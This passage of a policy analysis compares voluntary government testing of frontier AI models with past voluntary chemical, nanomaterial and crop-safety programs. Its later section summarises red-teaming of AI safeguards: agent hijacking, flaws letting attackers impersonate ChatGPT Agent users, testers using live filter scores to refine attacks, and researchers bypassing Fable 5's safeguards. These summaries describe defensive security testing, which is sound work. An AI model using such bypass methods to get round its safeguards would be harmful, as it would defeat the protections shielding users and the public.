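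The scores measure what companies published, which may differ from what they did. Wang and colleagues in effect counted nondisclosure against a company, as the buyers in the disclosure argument do. That is harsh for security, where a company may have good reason to keep its defenses secret. Companies disclosed much more about their models' capabilities. All sixteen published something on that subject, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces.

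Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, both through their 2024 testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. The point was one of thirty, or 3.3 percentage points, and without it Anthropic would have tied with Google. Rankings of this kind, like CAISI's announcements, give no extra credit for deeper testing.

### How developers publicize the tests

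Developers advertise government testing. On its page about voluntary commitments, Anthropic lists UK AISI, CAISI and METR, an independent evaluation group, among the organizations that have tested its models. The entry gives no results. Anthropic and OpenAI have also described government tests in their system cards, the longer reports they publish with new models.

However, a developer writes its own system card and can choose what to quote. When Anthropic brought back Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic itself told the public how highly CAISI thought of the safeguards. A false claim of this kind would be risky. According to BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission has already taken action against companies for unsupported claims about AI. But a developer can mislead without lying by reporting only the tests that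 went well.

People can notice a missing test if they have come to expect one. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* describes scrutiny of Anthropic in Britain after the Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The omission became news because the institute had been testing the company's main models for two years, and because a journalist found out about it. A developer that had never let the institute test its models might have drawn less criticism for the same decision.

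### What customers seem to want

There is little direct evidence that business customers pay more for a model because a government has tested it, and they do complain about cost. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey by the consulting firm Bain of nearly 1,000 companies, 40 percent of which put their savings from AI below 10 percent. One chief executive told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential" and growing. Customers worried about cost will not readily pay for a few extra weeks of testing.

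Safety features can also annoy customers. In September 2026, OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its Astra model might interrupt legitimate work. At about the same time, Anthropic promoted its new models by promising fewer interruptions, saying that safeguards would intervene 85 percent less often on medical and biology questions and that some users would see about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) noted that Anthropic, which was closer to selling shares, sounded more commercial. Anthropic evidently thought that customers wanted to hear about convenience, though reducing false alarms does not necessarily make a model more dangerous.

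Customers mostly lack a reason to ask about testing today, but insurers or auditors could give them one. According to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026), companies began reporting software flaws to one another voluntarily, and the practice gained force only when procurement rules, insurers and auditors started to expect it. An insurer could, for example, charge more to cover an untested model.

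### Stock-market listings

Investors are a newer audience. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, sold shares to the public in June 2026. Anthropic followed in November, and OpenAI was at an earlier stage of the process in September. Shareholders have a strong reason to care about disasters, because one could destroy the value of their shares. They also want growth, and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* pointed out that a listing puts a company under pressure to grow even faster.

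Securities law requires a company to describe its risks before it sells shares. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risk disclosures in Anthropic's roughly 300-page prospectus. Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." It also warned that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident, and that the company's ability to measure whether its models behave as intended "may decline." Warnings this general protect the company from complaints that it hid a danger, but they don't help an investor judge whether one developer tests its models better than another.

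Anthropic also listed its concern for safety as a business risk. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's warning that this stance could bring "disproportionate regulatory action." The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, thought that the company had played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, although it accepted having outside evaluators embedded in the company (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). If he is right, Anthropic expected investors to tolerate testing but not to reward much sacrifice.

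Some people expect government testing to matter more to investors. The day after the June order, Ram Varadarajan, head of the security company Acalvio, predicted to SecureWorld that national security clearances would become as important to a developer's valuation as its computing power. Collin Hogue-Spears of Black Duck, a software security firm, was more skeptical. He pointed out that a review doesn't give a developer access to any market unless Congress ties it to government contracts or export approvals.

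Anthropic's shareholders also have little direct say in how much testing it does. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust elects a majority of the board. Other shareholders' main way to show displeasure is to sell, which lowers the share price.

Investors clearly wanted Anthropic's stock, but nothing so far, including the price, suggests that they wanted it because CAISI had tested the company's models. *Anthropic makes mega $81B IPO* (Rogers, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold its shares for $83 each, above its announced range of $70 to $78, and raised $81.3 billion. The offering was the largest in history. The shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion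 valuation* (2026).

### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, the day Anthropic set that price, a group of prominent people published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. "Anthropic is not a safe AI company," they wrote, accusing it of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized the statement. The signers included the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, as well as Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible. *AISN #86* reported that more than 1,000 people had signed by November 24 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

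Few companies had a longer record of government testing than Anthropic, but that record did not prevent the center's criticism. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the center's three charges: that Anthropic warned about AI that improves itself while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, that in February 2026 it dropped its promises to pause development unilaterally, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Testing a finished model cannot answer these charges, because they concern the company's strategy and politics. One signer, Geoffrey Irving, had been chief scientist at UK AISI, so he knew better than most what its tests could establish.

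Advertising its safety work may even have made Anthropic a bigger target, because critics can hold a developer to its claims. The organizers said they singled it out because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company." When an employee named Coxon resigned over safety in September, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called the departure all the more striking because responsible development was central to the company's identity.

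Anthropic's explanation for dropping its promise to pause shows why testing is easier to keep up. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. A company that pauses could lose its lead. A test that fits into the weeks before a launch puts that lead at much less risk, so a company can continue testing whatever its rivals do.

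The statement did no obvious damage to the share sale, but investors had probably placed most of their orders before it appeared. It may have mattered more to people in the AI safety movement, who once gave Anthropic its good reputation. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes the company's "acrimonious split" with the movement, which helped create it. The movement cares about testing more than most customers or shareholders do, but it is also the least likely of the three to accept a government test as proof of safety.

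### When every rival has signed

Once five developers had American testing agreements, signing one did little to set a developer apart, and Meta stood out for not signing. In the example with three developers, a developer that refuses may get only 30, instead of the average price of 60 it would get by signing.

Developers that have already signed still have a reason to want their rivals to join, even though they would then stand out less. After Bhopal, the public blamed chemical companies that had nothing to do with the accident. Lenox (2004) argues in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that one firm's failure often harms the whole industry. A disaster caused by an untested model could bring distrust and new rules for every AI developer, so each one benefits if testers examine its competitors' models too.

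A government that insisted on the same thorough test for every developer could get a lot of access, because each would fear being the only holdout. In the example, a developer would sign as long as signing cost less than 30. But CAISI negotiates with each developer separately, so a developer that wants only to avoid suspicion can seek the least demanding agreement that still counts as signing. The safest developer loses the most under this arrangement, since buyers would pay it 90 if they could read its results, so it has the strongest commercial reason to ask the testers to publish them.

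## When regulators asked firms to test products voluntarily

Governments that test AI ask developers for evidence about their products that the developers may prefer to keep private, whereas programs such as 33/50 and Performance Track asked companies to run their factories more cleanly. Regulators have also asked the makers of industrial chemicals, nanomaterials and genetically engineered crops for evidence about their products. Participation in those product programs ranged from nearly universal to very low, and companies were much more willing to hand over evidence they already had than to produce more.

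### The High Production Volume Challenge

In 1998, EPA looked for public test results on about 2,800 chemicals that companies made in or imported into the United States in amounts of at least a million pounds a year. It looked for results in six basic areas, including short-term poisoning, genetic damage and harm to aquatic life. It found none for 43 percent of the chemicals and a full set for only 7 percent.

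The Toxic Substances Control Act let EPA order tests by issuing a "test rule". EPA first had to show that existing data were insufficient, that testing was necessary, and that the chemical either might pose an unreasonable risk or was used widely enough to expose many people or much of the environment. This was hard to do for an untested chemical. In *Chemical Regulation*, testimony for Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), Stephenson (2006) told senators that a test rule could take 2 to 10 years. By then, EPA had ordered tests of fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when it began its reviews in 1979.

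The Clinton administration threatened to use this power anyway. IndustryWeek's *Gore Threatens New Toxic Release Mandates* reports that Vice President Al Gore, speaking on the eve of Earth Day 1998, challenged companies to produce complete data and said that EPA would otherwise propose regulations to force them. At the same time, the chemical industry's trade association announced its own plan to test more chemicals, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Fighting for a Cleaner Environment*.

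EPA launched the High Production Volume (HPV) Challenge that October, together with two industry associations and the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group. Companies had 13 months to volunteer their chemicals, and EPA would then order tests of the rest, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Industry to Test 2,800 Major Chemicals for Health, Environmental Effects*.

A company "sponsored" a chemical by sending EPA a letter that named the chemical and the year work would begin. The company then submitted summaries of existing studies and a plan for filling any gaps. EPA posted these online, and anyone could comment for 120 days before testing started. Sponsors were to finish by the end of 2004.

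Unlike AI developers, sponsors got a kind of legal relief, though from a rule that did not yet exist. In *Making Chemical Commitments*, EPA promised to leave sponsored chemicals out of the proposed test rule. Sponsors could also set more flexible schedules, group similar chemicals together, and avoid the export notices that a test rule would trigger. According to EPA's *Data Collection and Development on High Production Volume (HPV) Chemicals* (2000), a company that waited until EPA had proposed to test its chemical could still volunteer, but it had to supply full study reports as well as summaries.

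Volunteering probably looked cheaper than waiting. San Diego Earth Times' *New $500 million chemical testing program* gave a total cost that works out to about $180,000 per chemical, and quoted an Environmental Defense Fund lawyer who called the program "cheaper and more efficient from industry's perspective" than the alternative. Makers of the same chemical could also form a consortium and share the cost.

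### Many sponsors, fewer finished results

More than 190 companies signed up in the first round, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Companies Volunteer Early to Fill Key Data Gaps on Over 1,100 Chemicals*. By November 2000, EPA had commitments from 469 companies for 2,155 chemicals, though some commitments still lacked details.

In *High Hopes, Low Marks* (2007), Richard Denison, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund (by then called Environmental Defense), counted the chemicals that companies had sponsored. He excluded those that EPA had exempted, that companies no longer made in large amounts, or that foreign and American agencies were already handling. Companies had sponsored 1,899 of the remaining 2,164, or 88 percent.

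Sponsors were slower to deliver. By July 2007, two and a half years after the deadline, they had sent at least a first submission for 80 percent of these chemicals and a final one for 51 percent. Denison gave the industry a B+ for sponsorship and an F for final submissions. His group had helped launch the Challenge and wanted a stronger law, so it had reasons both to defend the program and to criticize it, but anyone could check his counts against public records.

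Most of the data came from companies' files. EPA's *Status and Future Directions of the High Production Volume Challenge Program* reported in 2004 that sponsors had supplied about 11,600 existing studies, 59 percent of them not previously public. EPA rightly called this a major success. Sponsors proposed new tests for fewer than 10 percent of the required results and estimated many of the others from computer models or tests of similar chemicals.

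The rules allowed estimates, which can save money and spare laboratory animals, but sponsors seem to have relied on them too much. For 83 percent of the 404 first submissions that EPA or Environmental Defense reviewed, at least one of them said more testing was or might be needed. Denison graded each submission he reviewed, and the average fell from 3.4 out of 4 in 2001 to 1.8 in 2006. Companies may have started with their best-studied chemicals, which would explain some of the decline. The submissions were also drafts, and many sponsors revised them after criticism, but nobody could require them to.

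The Challenge still covered far more chemicals than compulsion had. After less than nine years, sponsors or international reviewers considered the data complete for 959 chemicals, whereas EPA had gotten about 200 tested in three decades. However, the 959 had only basic screening, and EPA had barely begun to check the results.

### What happened to the companies that refused

Companies left 265 eligible chemicals without a sponsor. EPA called these "orphans" and had promised to order tests of them. It proposed its first test rule, for 37 chemicals, in December 2000. According to EPA, the final rule came out in March 2006 and covered 17 chemicals, one of which the agency dropped later that year. Some of the original 37 may have left the list because companies volunteered to sponsor them in the meantime, as EPA allowed.

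By mid-2007, EPA had ordered tests of only 6 percent of the orphan chemicals. It continued to add more, and more than 13 years after the launch, Denison and Tracy (2012) supported a proposed rule for a final batch of 45. EPA wanted tests of 23 of these and planned to require notice before any significant new use of the others. A company that had refused in 1999 could therefore have avoided testing for a decade or more.

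Few companies could have known this when they had to choose. The threat had a deadline and applied to each chemical separately, so a company could not free ride on the sponsors of other chemicals, and volunteering was more likely to be worth its cost. But EPA tied the threat to whether companies signed up. In 2000 it said it did not plan to write test rules for chemicals that companies had already sponsored, and by 2004 it was sending letters to sponsors whose plans were overdue. Three years later, sponsors had still not made a first submission for 31 of the chemicals sponsored directly with EPA.

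The industry's response to newer chemicals suggests that the threat had mattered. By 2002, another 574 eligible chemicals had passed a million pounds a year. The industry set up its own program for them in 2005, without a similar ultimatum from EPA. Companies sponsored 40 percent of these chemicals, compared with 88 percent in the original program, and no data from the new program were public by July 2007. The comparison is imperfect because companies were still busy with the first program and had already seen how slowly EPA dealt with orphans.

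### The Voluntary Children's Chemical Evaluation Program

In December 2000, EPA announced a smaller program in which it asked for more detailed evidence on whether 23 chemicals found in human tissue, food, water or air endangered children. The request had three tiers. In the first, a sponsor summarized what it knew about a chemical's toxicity and how children came into contact with it. A panel of experts reviewed the summary, and EPA then decided whether it needed the further studies in the second tier, and later those in the third. Sponsors committed to one tier at a time.

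Thirty-five companies and 10 consortia sponsored 20 of the 23 chemicals. EPA said that one of the remaining three was a pesticide, which falls under a different law, and that the other two were no longer in production. By that account, participation was complete. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA's Voluntary Chemical Evaluation Program Did Not Achieve Children's Health Protection Goals* (2011) shows how far each chemical got in the program.

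| Outcome after ten years | Chemicals |
| --- | --- |
| No company sponsored the chemical | 3 |
| Sponsor never sent the first-tier information | 5 |
| EPA never decided whether it needed more | 2 |
| EPA asked for more and the sponsor did not provide it | 7 |
| EPA had the data it needed | 6 |

EPA asked for higher-tier studies of seven chemicals, including benzene, toluene and three flame retardants, and received none. Some of the refusals were not evasions, since EPA said the sponsors of two of the flame retardants were giving up the chemicals anyway. For the third, EPA tried to negotiate an enforceable agreement to test, and the sponsor promised to take the chemical off the market instead. Withdrawing it may have protected children better than another study would have.

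Still, the design gave companies a reason to stop just when the first tier had left questions open and regulators wanted more data. The next tier would cost more, and its results could hurt sales or lead to regulation. UK AISI's tests of AI models also become more intensive after a worrying result. An AI developer could stop cooperating at that point too, but the testers would already have had access to the model and seen the result.

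According to EPA, the five sponsors that never sent anything dropped out when they learned that they would have to pay for the expert panels themselves, because the agency had stopped funding them. Companies also got little recognition for taking part, because EPA did little to publicize their work.

The program shows that companies will leave a badly run voluntary scheme when they face no penalty for leaving. The EPA Office of Inspector General went further than this evidence allows when it concluded that EPA had shown it could not protect children's health through a voluntary program. EPA set no firm deadlines and took almost three years to decide what it needed on one of the flame retardants. It chose chemicals that already had plenty of data and left out phthalates, a group of chemicals found in toys that were already causing concern. It also reserved the right to issue a rule requiring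 tests but never did so. A better-run program, backed by a threat that EPA was prepared to carry out, might have kept more companies. By 2011 the program had stopped operating, but EPA had neither formally ended it nor replaced it.

### Reporting on nanomaterials

EPA tried again in January 2008 with the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program. Nanoscale materials are substances engineered at sizes of roughly 1 to 100 billionths of a meter, where chemicals can behave differently than they do at larger sizes. In the program's basic part, companies reported what they already knew about their materials, including their properties, uses and hazards. In the in-depth part, they would work with EPA to plan and carry out new tests.

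In an interim report a year later, EPA said that 29 companies and trade associations had joined the basic part and reported on 123 materials. Only four companies had agreed to join the in-depth part. EPA estimated that about 90 percent of the nanoscale materials probably on sale had gone unreported, and many of the reports it received lacked data on hazards or exposure. It concluded that most companies were not inclined to test their materials voluntarily. The program ended in December 2009, and in 2017 EPA issued a rule that required companies to report information they already had.

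Britain's environment department had run a similar scheme from September 2006 to September 2008. It asked only for existing information, much like the basic part of the American program, and received about a dozen submissions. In November 2008 the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, an official advisory body, recommended making the reporting compulsory.

The low numbers in both countries show that an undemanding request is not enough to attract companies. A firm that reported its material disclosed information its competitors might want and drew a regulator's attention to the material. If it kept quiet, few people would notice, because many others had done the same. EPA had said it might regulate later, but unlike in the HPV Challenge, it had not set a date after which it would order tests of particular materials.

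### FDA's consultations on engineered crops

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had much more success with genetically engineered crops. Under a 1992 policy, it invites developers to consult it before they sell food from a new crop. The developer compares the new food with its conventional counterpart, looking for new toxins, allergens or changes in nutrition, and sends a summary to FDA, whose scientists ask questions. If the answers satisfy them, FDA sends a letter saying that it has no further questions and reminding the developer of its continuing responsibility for the food's safety. Like UK AISI's feedback, the letter is not an approval.

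FDA has completed more than 150 of these consultations and has said that, as far as it knows, developers have completed one for every such crop on the American food market. FDA may not know about every crop, but most engineered crops also had to pass a compulsory Agriculture Department review before farmers could grow them freely, so a developer that skipped FDA would have been easy to spot. Participation has been close to universal for conventional genetic engineering. It is less certain for gene editing, because a 2020 rule exempted some gene-edited crops from the Agriculture Department's review until a court struck the rule down in December 2024.

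Fear of a new mandate is a weak explanation for why developers consulted FDA. In January 2001, FDA proposed requiring developers to notify it at least 120 days before selling food from an engineered crop. It never adopted the rule, and developers kept consulting the agency voluntarily.

Pressure from buyers is a more likely reason. Grain companies mix harvests from many farms, so one troublesome crop can spoil a large supply, and food manufacturers sell the result under their own brands. In 2000, StarLink corn, which the government had allowed only in animal feed, turned up in taco shells. Food companies recalled hundreds of products, and foreign customers bought less American corn. After that, few buyers would have wanted a crop whose developer had not talked to FDA. But EPA had set the limit on StarLink under a compulsory pesticide law. The episode therefore shows that buyers fear crops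 that lack required permission, and only suggests that they insist on a letter from a voluntary consultation.

FDA's consultation costs little extra for a developer that wants to sell engineered crops abroad, because the European Union, Japan and other importers require their own approvals, which call for most of the same safety data. Selling a crop without such an approval can be very expensive. In 2013 China began turning away American corn that contained a Syngenta trait it had not approved, and Syngenta later settled lawsuits from American farmers and grain companies for about $1.5 billion. The trait had been through FDA's consultation, but FDA's letter alone was not enough for foreign buyers.

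FDA's legal powers are also stronger than EPA's were. EPA had to justify a new rule before it could make a chemical company do anything, while FDA can act against a single product under existing law. Selling unsafe food is illegal, and FDA can go to court to seize it or stop its sale. If a crop contains an added substance that experts do not generally recognize as safe, FDA can treat it as an unapproved food additive, which the company may not sell. A developer that consults FDA finds out, before spending money on a launch, whether the agency is likely to object.

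Despite high participation, FDA's reviews have been less thorough than they could be. FDA relies mainly on the developer's own summary and does not run its own tests. In 2002 the GAO recommended that FDA check some of these summaries against the companies' raw data.

### Comparing the four programs

| | HPV Challenge | Children's program | Nanoscale program | FDA consultations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
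| Threat | Test rule after a set date, rarely carried out | Possible test rule, never used | Possible future regulation, no date | Action against an unsafe product after sale |
| Buyer demand | No clear sign of any | No clear sign of any | No clear sign of any | Probably strong |
| Entry cost | Moderate; companies could use old studies and share costs | Low at first, rising with each tier | Low for reporting, high for testing | Low, because other regulators need similar data |
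| Participation | 88 percent of eligible chemicals | 20 of 23 chemicals | About 10 percent of materials | Nearly all known crops |
| Depth | Basic screening, about half complete by 2007 | Enough data on 6 chemicals | Mostly existing data; 4 companies agreed to test | Review of the developer's summary |

Threats seem to affect participation most when they specify a product and a date. After EPA made such a threat in 1998, companies sponsored most of the chemicals, but few joined after its vague warning about nanomaterials. A threat that ends when a company signs up does nothing to make the company finish. The children's program started with almost complete participation, but every request for deeper study failed.

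All three EPA programs got more from companies' files than from new tests. FDA's program fits this pattern too, since developers mostly bring data they need for other purposes. AI testing should be easier to volunteer for because CAISI and UK AISI run their own tests, whereas a chemical company had to pay for each new study. An AI developer mainly has to provide access and staff time, and perhaps give up some days before a launch. Deeper tests still demand more of the developer. If AI developers behave like the chemical sponsors, they will readily accept a few days of testing but resist when testers want several more weeks because of a bad result.

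These cases give little support to the participation paradox, in which programs with bigger rewards have fewer members. The nanoscale program had the lowest participation and offered almost no reward. FDA's letter is probably worth the most to a company, and nearly every developer gets one. But the letter's value comes largely from buyers, so FDA has not had to justify any special favor to developers by making the process harder.

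Four programs cannot settle which of these causes matters most. EPA ran three of them under the same weak law, so they are not really independent cases. FDA's program differs from those three in its buyers, export markets, legal powers and small number of developers, and any of these could explain its success. The participation figures also count different things, since a chemical with a sponsor, a material on a list and a crop with a letter do not represent the same amount of work.

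Like the crop companies, AI developers are few, run many safety tests for their own use, and make products that governments can single out, as the export controls on Anthropic showed. But they have no buyer that refuses a product until a government has reviewed it.

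## What developers learn from government testers

Government testers may also find a way to misuse a model before criminals do, so the developer can quietly block it. Unlike official recognition, this benefit grows with the depth of the test, because testers with more time and access tend to find more.

### What a government can add

Governments keep much of what they know about weapons and hacking secret, so the experts a developer can hire may not recognize which details in a model's answer would help someone build a bomb. Specialists with security clearances, working in a secure government facility, can identify those details and tell the developer which kinds of answers to block without explaining all the reasons.

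The clearest example is Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons, to build a filter that detects attempts to use Claude for nuclear weapons work. Anthropic described the project as combining the government's knowledge of the subject with the company's technical skill. Anthropic has applied the filter to real conversations, and early data suggested that it worked well. The company also planned to share its approach with an industry group so that other developers could build similar filters with the agency. This would save them some of the work of developing a method, but they would still need the government's help.

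A government tester may also see models from several competing companies, and a weakness in one can suggest what to look for in the next. CAISI's evaluations have included models that nobody outside the developer could otherwise examine. Private testers can also see competing companies' models, though. CAISI and UK AISI worked with a private company, Gray Swan, to study attacks on AI agents, as NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes.

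OpenAI has argued that testing the most advanced systems takes "technical expertise, resources, and access that no state can fully replicate." The company wants federal testing instead of a different regime in each state, so the argument serves its interests. But OpenAI is right that California cannot call on nuclear weapons laboratories the way the federal government can.

### Weaknesses that companies fixed

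OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both published on September 12, are the best public evidence of what developers learn. The table is based on the companies' own descriptions.

| | CAISI and OpenAI | UK AISI and OpenAI | Both institutes and Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
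| Product | ChatGPT Agent | Biological safeguards on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Safeguards on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 |
| Access | Early access, then the released product | Prototype safeguards, models without some guardrails, internal policies | Early safeguards, models with and without protection, internal documents |
| Period | July 2025 | May to August 2025 | In stages over about a year |
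| Finding | Two security flaws | More than a dozen reports of weaknesses | A range of weaknesses in the filters |
| Change | Fix within one business day | Product fixes, better enforcement, retrained filters | Patches, better detection, one redesign |

CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which could use websites on a person's behalf. Under certain conditions, the flaws would have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could reach and impersonate the user on sites where they had logged in. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but after more work it built a demonstration attack that succeeded about half the time. A quick automated test would probably have missed that attackers could use the flaws. CAISI seems to have found them after the product's release, so they are better evidence for the value of continued testing than of testing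 before launch.

UK AISI tested biological safeguards in more depth. OpenAI let the testers read the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations for danger, and switched off the system that would normally have banned their accounts. The two teams met about once a week. The testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers tried again. According to OpenAI, UK AISI believed that the safeguards had become substantially stronger by the end. Attacks that defeated the whole system still seem to have been possible, but they took sophisticated techniques, and developing one would have set off many warnings.

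Anthropic gave the testers live scores from its filters, which showed them how close an attempt had come to being detected. At critical times the teams were in touch daily. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards after one discovery, because a patch would have left the underlying problem in place. The company was still working on the most recent finding when it published its account.

The testers have confirmed the outline of these stories but added little detail. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the institute benefited from non-public tools and information about safeguards, and refers readers to the companies' posts for details. NIST also refers readers to those posts, which it says describe "concrete security improvements." The companies are therefore unlikely to have invented the fixes, but they chose which findings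 to describe. Testers who need a company's permission to test its systems again also have a reason to avoid criticizing it.

CAISI's staff gave a more independent account of an earlier test of agent hijacking on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In agent hijacking, an attacker tricks an AI agent into working against its user. The upgraded version resisted known attacks much better than the old one, but when CAISI and UK AISI designed new attacks for it, the success rate "increased dramatically," according to NIST. A developer that had tested only the known attacks would have thought its model much safer than it was.

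### Why the right to stay silent can encourage testing

A developer that looks for problems may find some it doesn't want the public to know about. The earlier disclosure argument, that buyers suspect the worst of a silent seller, assumed that developers already had test results. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) asked whether a firm would run the test at all.

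In their model, a firm must pay for testing to learn how harmful its product is, and buyers know only the range of possible harm. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm publishes good results and withholds bad ones, so buyers cannot tell whether a firm that publishes nothing is hiding a bad result or has not tested. If disclosure is mandatory, a firm that tests must publish whatever it finds, so buyers know that a firm that publishes nothing has not tested.

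Suppose half of all AI models will do each buyer 12 worth of harm and the other half will do none, so the average is 6. A developer's profit is (20 − *h*)² ÷ 4, where *h* is the harm buyers expect. This formula comes from a straight-line demand curve, and the numbers are invented. A test would cost half of the developers 20 and the other half 40.

| | Disclosure is voluntary | Disclosure is mandatory |
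| --- | --- | --- |
| Profit after a good result | 100 | 100 |
| Profit after a bad result | 36 | 16 |
| Profit without a test | 36 | 49 |
| Expected gain from testing | 32 | 9 |
| Who tests | Developers that can test for 20 | Nobody |

When disclosure is voluntary, two-thirds of the developers that disclose no result are untested and a third are hiding a bad one. Buyers therefore expect harm of 8 from such a developer, which leaves it a profit of 36. Testing gives it an even chance of raising that profit to 100, and a bad result costs it only the price of the test because it can hide the result. When disclosure is mandatory, a bad result cuts its profit from 49 to 16, so testing is worth only 9.

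Polinsky and Shavell proved that either rule can be better for the public. In this example, voluntary disclosure leads to more testing, which helps buyers make better choices. That benefit is worth 4.5 per developer, but the tests cost an average of 10, so society would do better with mandatory disclosure. Cheaper tests or more dangerous products could reverse that result.

They found that the same reasoning holds if firms are liable only for negligence, because a firm that takes the required care does not have to pay. If firms must compensate buyers for all harm, buyers need not worry about a product's risks, so the two disclosure rules have the same effect. But their model covers only harm to buyers. If an AI system helps someone attack a hospital that never bought it, customers may not punish the developer, in which case the developer has less to gain from a good test result.

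### When the tester is the government

A developer that volunteers for government testing can usually keep a bad result from its customers, but the government will know about it. The developer loses little if officials only pass the finding on, but a bad result becomes expensive if they press for a delay or restrict sales. In the example, a developer that pays 20 for a test would volunteer only if it expected the official response to a bad result to cost it less than 24. The chance of a bad result is 50%, so a response costing 24 would mean an expected loss of 12, which is the amount by which the expected gain exceeds the price of the test.

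In the summer of 2026, export controls kept Fable 5 off the market for 18 days. This gave developers reason to expect greater harm from testing, although the finding behind the controls came from researchers at Amazon rather than government testers. A cautious developer could test its model privately first and show the government only a version that it expected to do well. Even then, the government might obtain the private results, because, as Polinsky and Shavell observed, a state can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath.

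The economic model assumes that a firm cannot make its product safer after a bad result, but OpenAI and Anthropic both did. If a developer in the example could repair a harmful model for 10, it would earn 100 after a good result and 90 after a bad one, even with mandatory disclosure, compared with 49 if it did not test. Testing would then be worth 46, enough to persuade every developer to test.

The prospect of the government learning about a problem should therefore deter developers mainly when the problem is hard to fix. OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws in a day. A model's skill at hacking is much harder to remove, partly because customers pay for the programming ability that comes with it. Developers do let CAISI measure such skills, often with the safeguards off. But the fixes the two companies describe all concern safeguards and product security, where a bad test result helped them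 more than it hurt them.

### Competition from private testers

Developers can find many of these flaws without a government. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* described an automated system trained to attack the company's browser agent, so that OpenAI could fix weaknesses before anyone exploited them. Outside researchers find others. According to SecurityWeek, the security company Zenity told OpenAI about a flaw involving ChatGPT agents in June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it four days later. Zenity's result was much like CAISI's a year earlier.

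Most of the testing during UK AISI's four months of work happened elsewhere. OpenAI counted more than 5,000 hours of other testing of its biological safeguards, over three campaigns. Anthropic said that public bounty programs, which pay people to report flaws, produce many varied reports, while specialized teams can find subtler problems. Government testers are one source of such specialists, but they can miss problems too. Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards after government testers had examined them.

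Neither company credits classified information for any particular finding in its account. The companies might not have been allowed to say so, but the findings they describe seem to have come from skilled people with unusually good access. A developer could give a private firm the same access. As companies' own teams grow, and as they train AI systems to search for flaws, ordinary security testing by a government will teach them less. CAISI, with $10 million a year, will struggle to keep up.

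Secret knowledge about weapons should keep its value for longer, although some of the government's work in this field passes through private firms. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks developed through a partnership with CAISI. The test is meant to help agencies judge how dangerous a model is, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A developer with access to such a benchmark may learn part of what a government tester would have told it.

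### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The June 2026 executive order also offered companies information about software flaws, through a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle that opened in mid-July. The Treasury manages it with help from other agencies, and a White House official said it would use closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to discover flaws (CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*). Reports go to a platform at Carnegie Mellon University, where automated tools check them, remove duplicates and pick out the most urgent. Human analysts can then coordinate with the software's makers. The White House (2026) promised to give defenders "prioritized and actionable threat and remediation information."

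AI developers run a lot of other people's software, so a warning about flaws in it could help them protect their own systems. The government also knows which targets interest foreign spies and criminal gangs, so it can tell developers which flaws to fix first. Early warnings matter because attackers are fast. The security company Mandiant said in March that patches arrived an average of seven days after attackers had a way to exploit a flaw, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026).

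Experts interviewed a month after the launch doubted that Gold Eagle would see enough flaws to be very useful. Dan Lorenc, head of the security company Chainguard, expected most people to keep reporting flaws directly to the software's maintainers. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in flaw reporting, said the Carnegie Mellon group lacked the funding for enough analysts. Without more money, reports could wait weeks or months. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and Chainguard have all started their own coordination projects, and Alex Stamos, security chief at Corridor, saw "no need for the government to step in."

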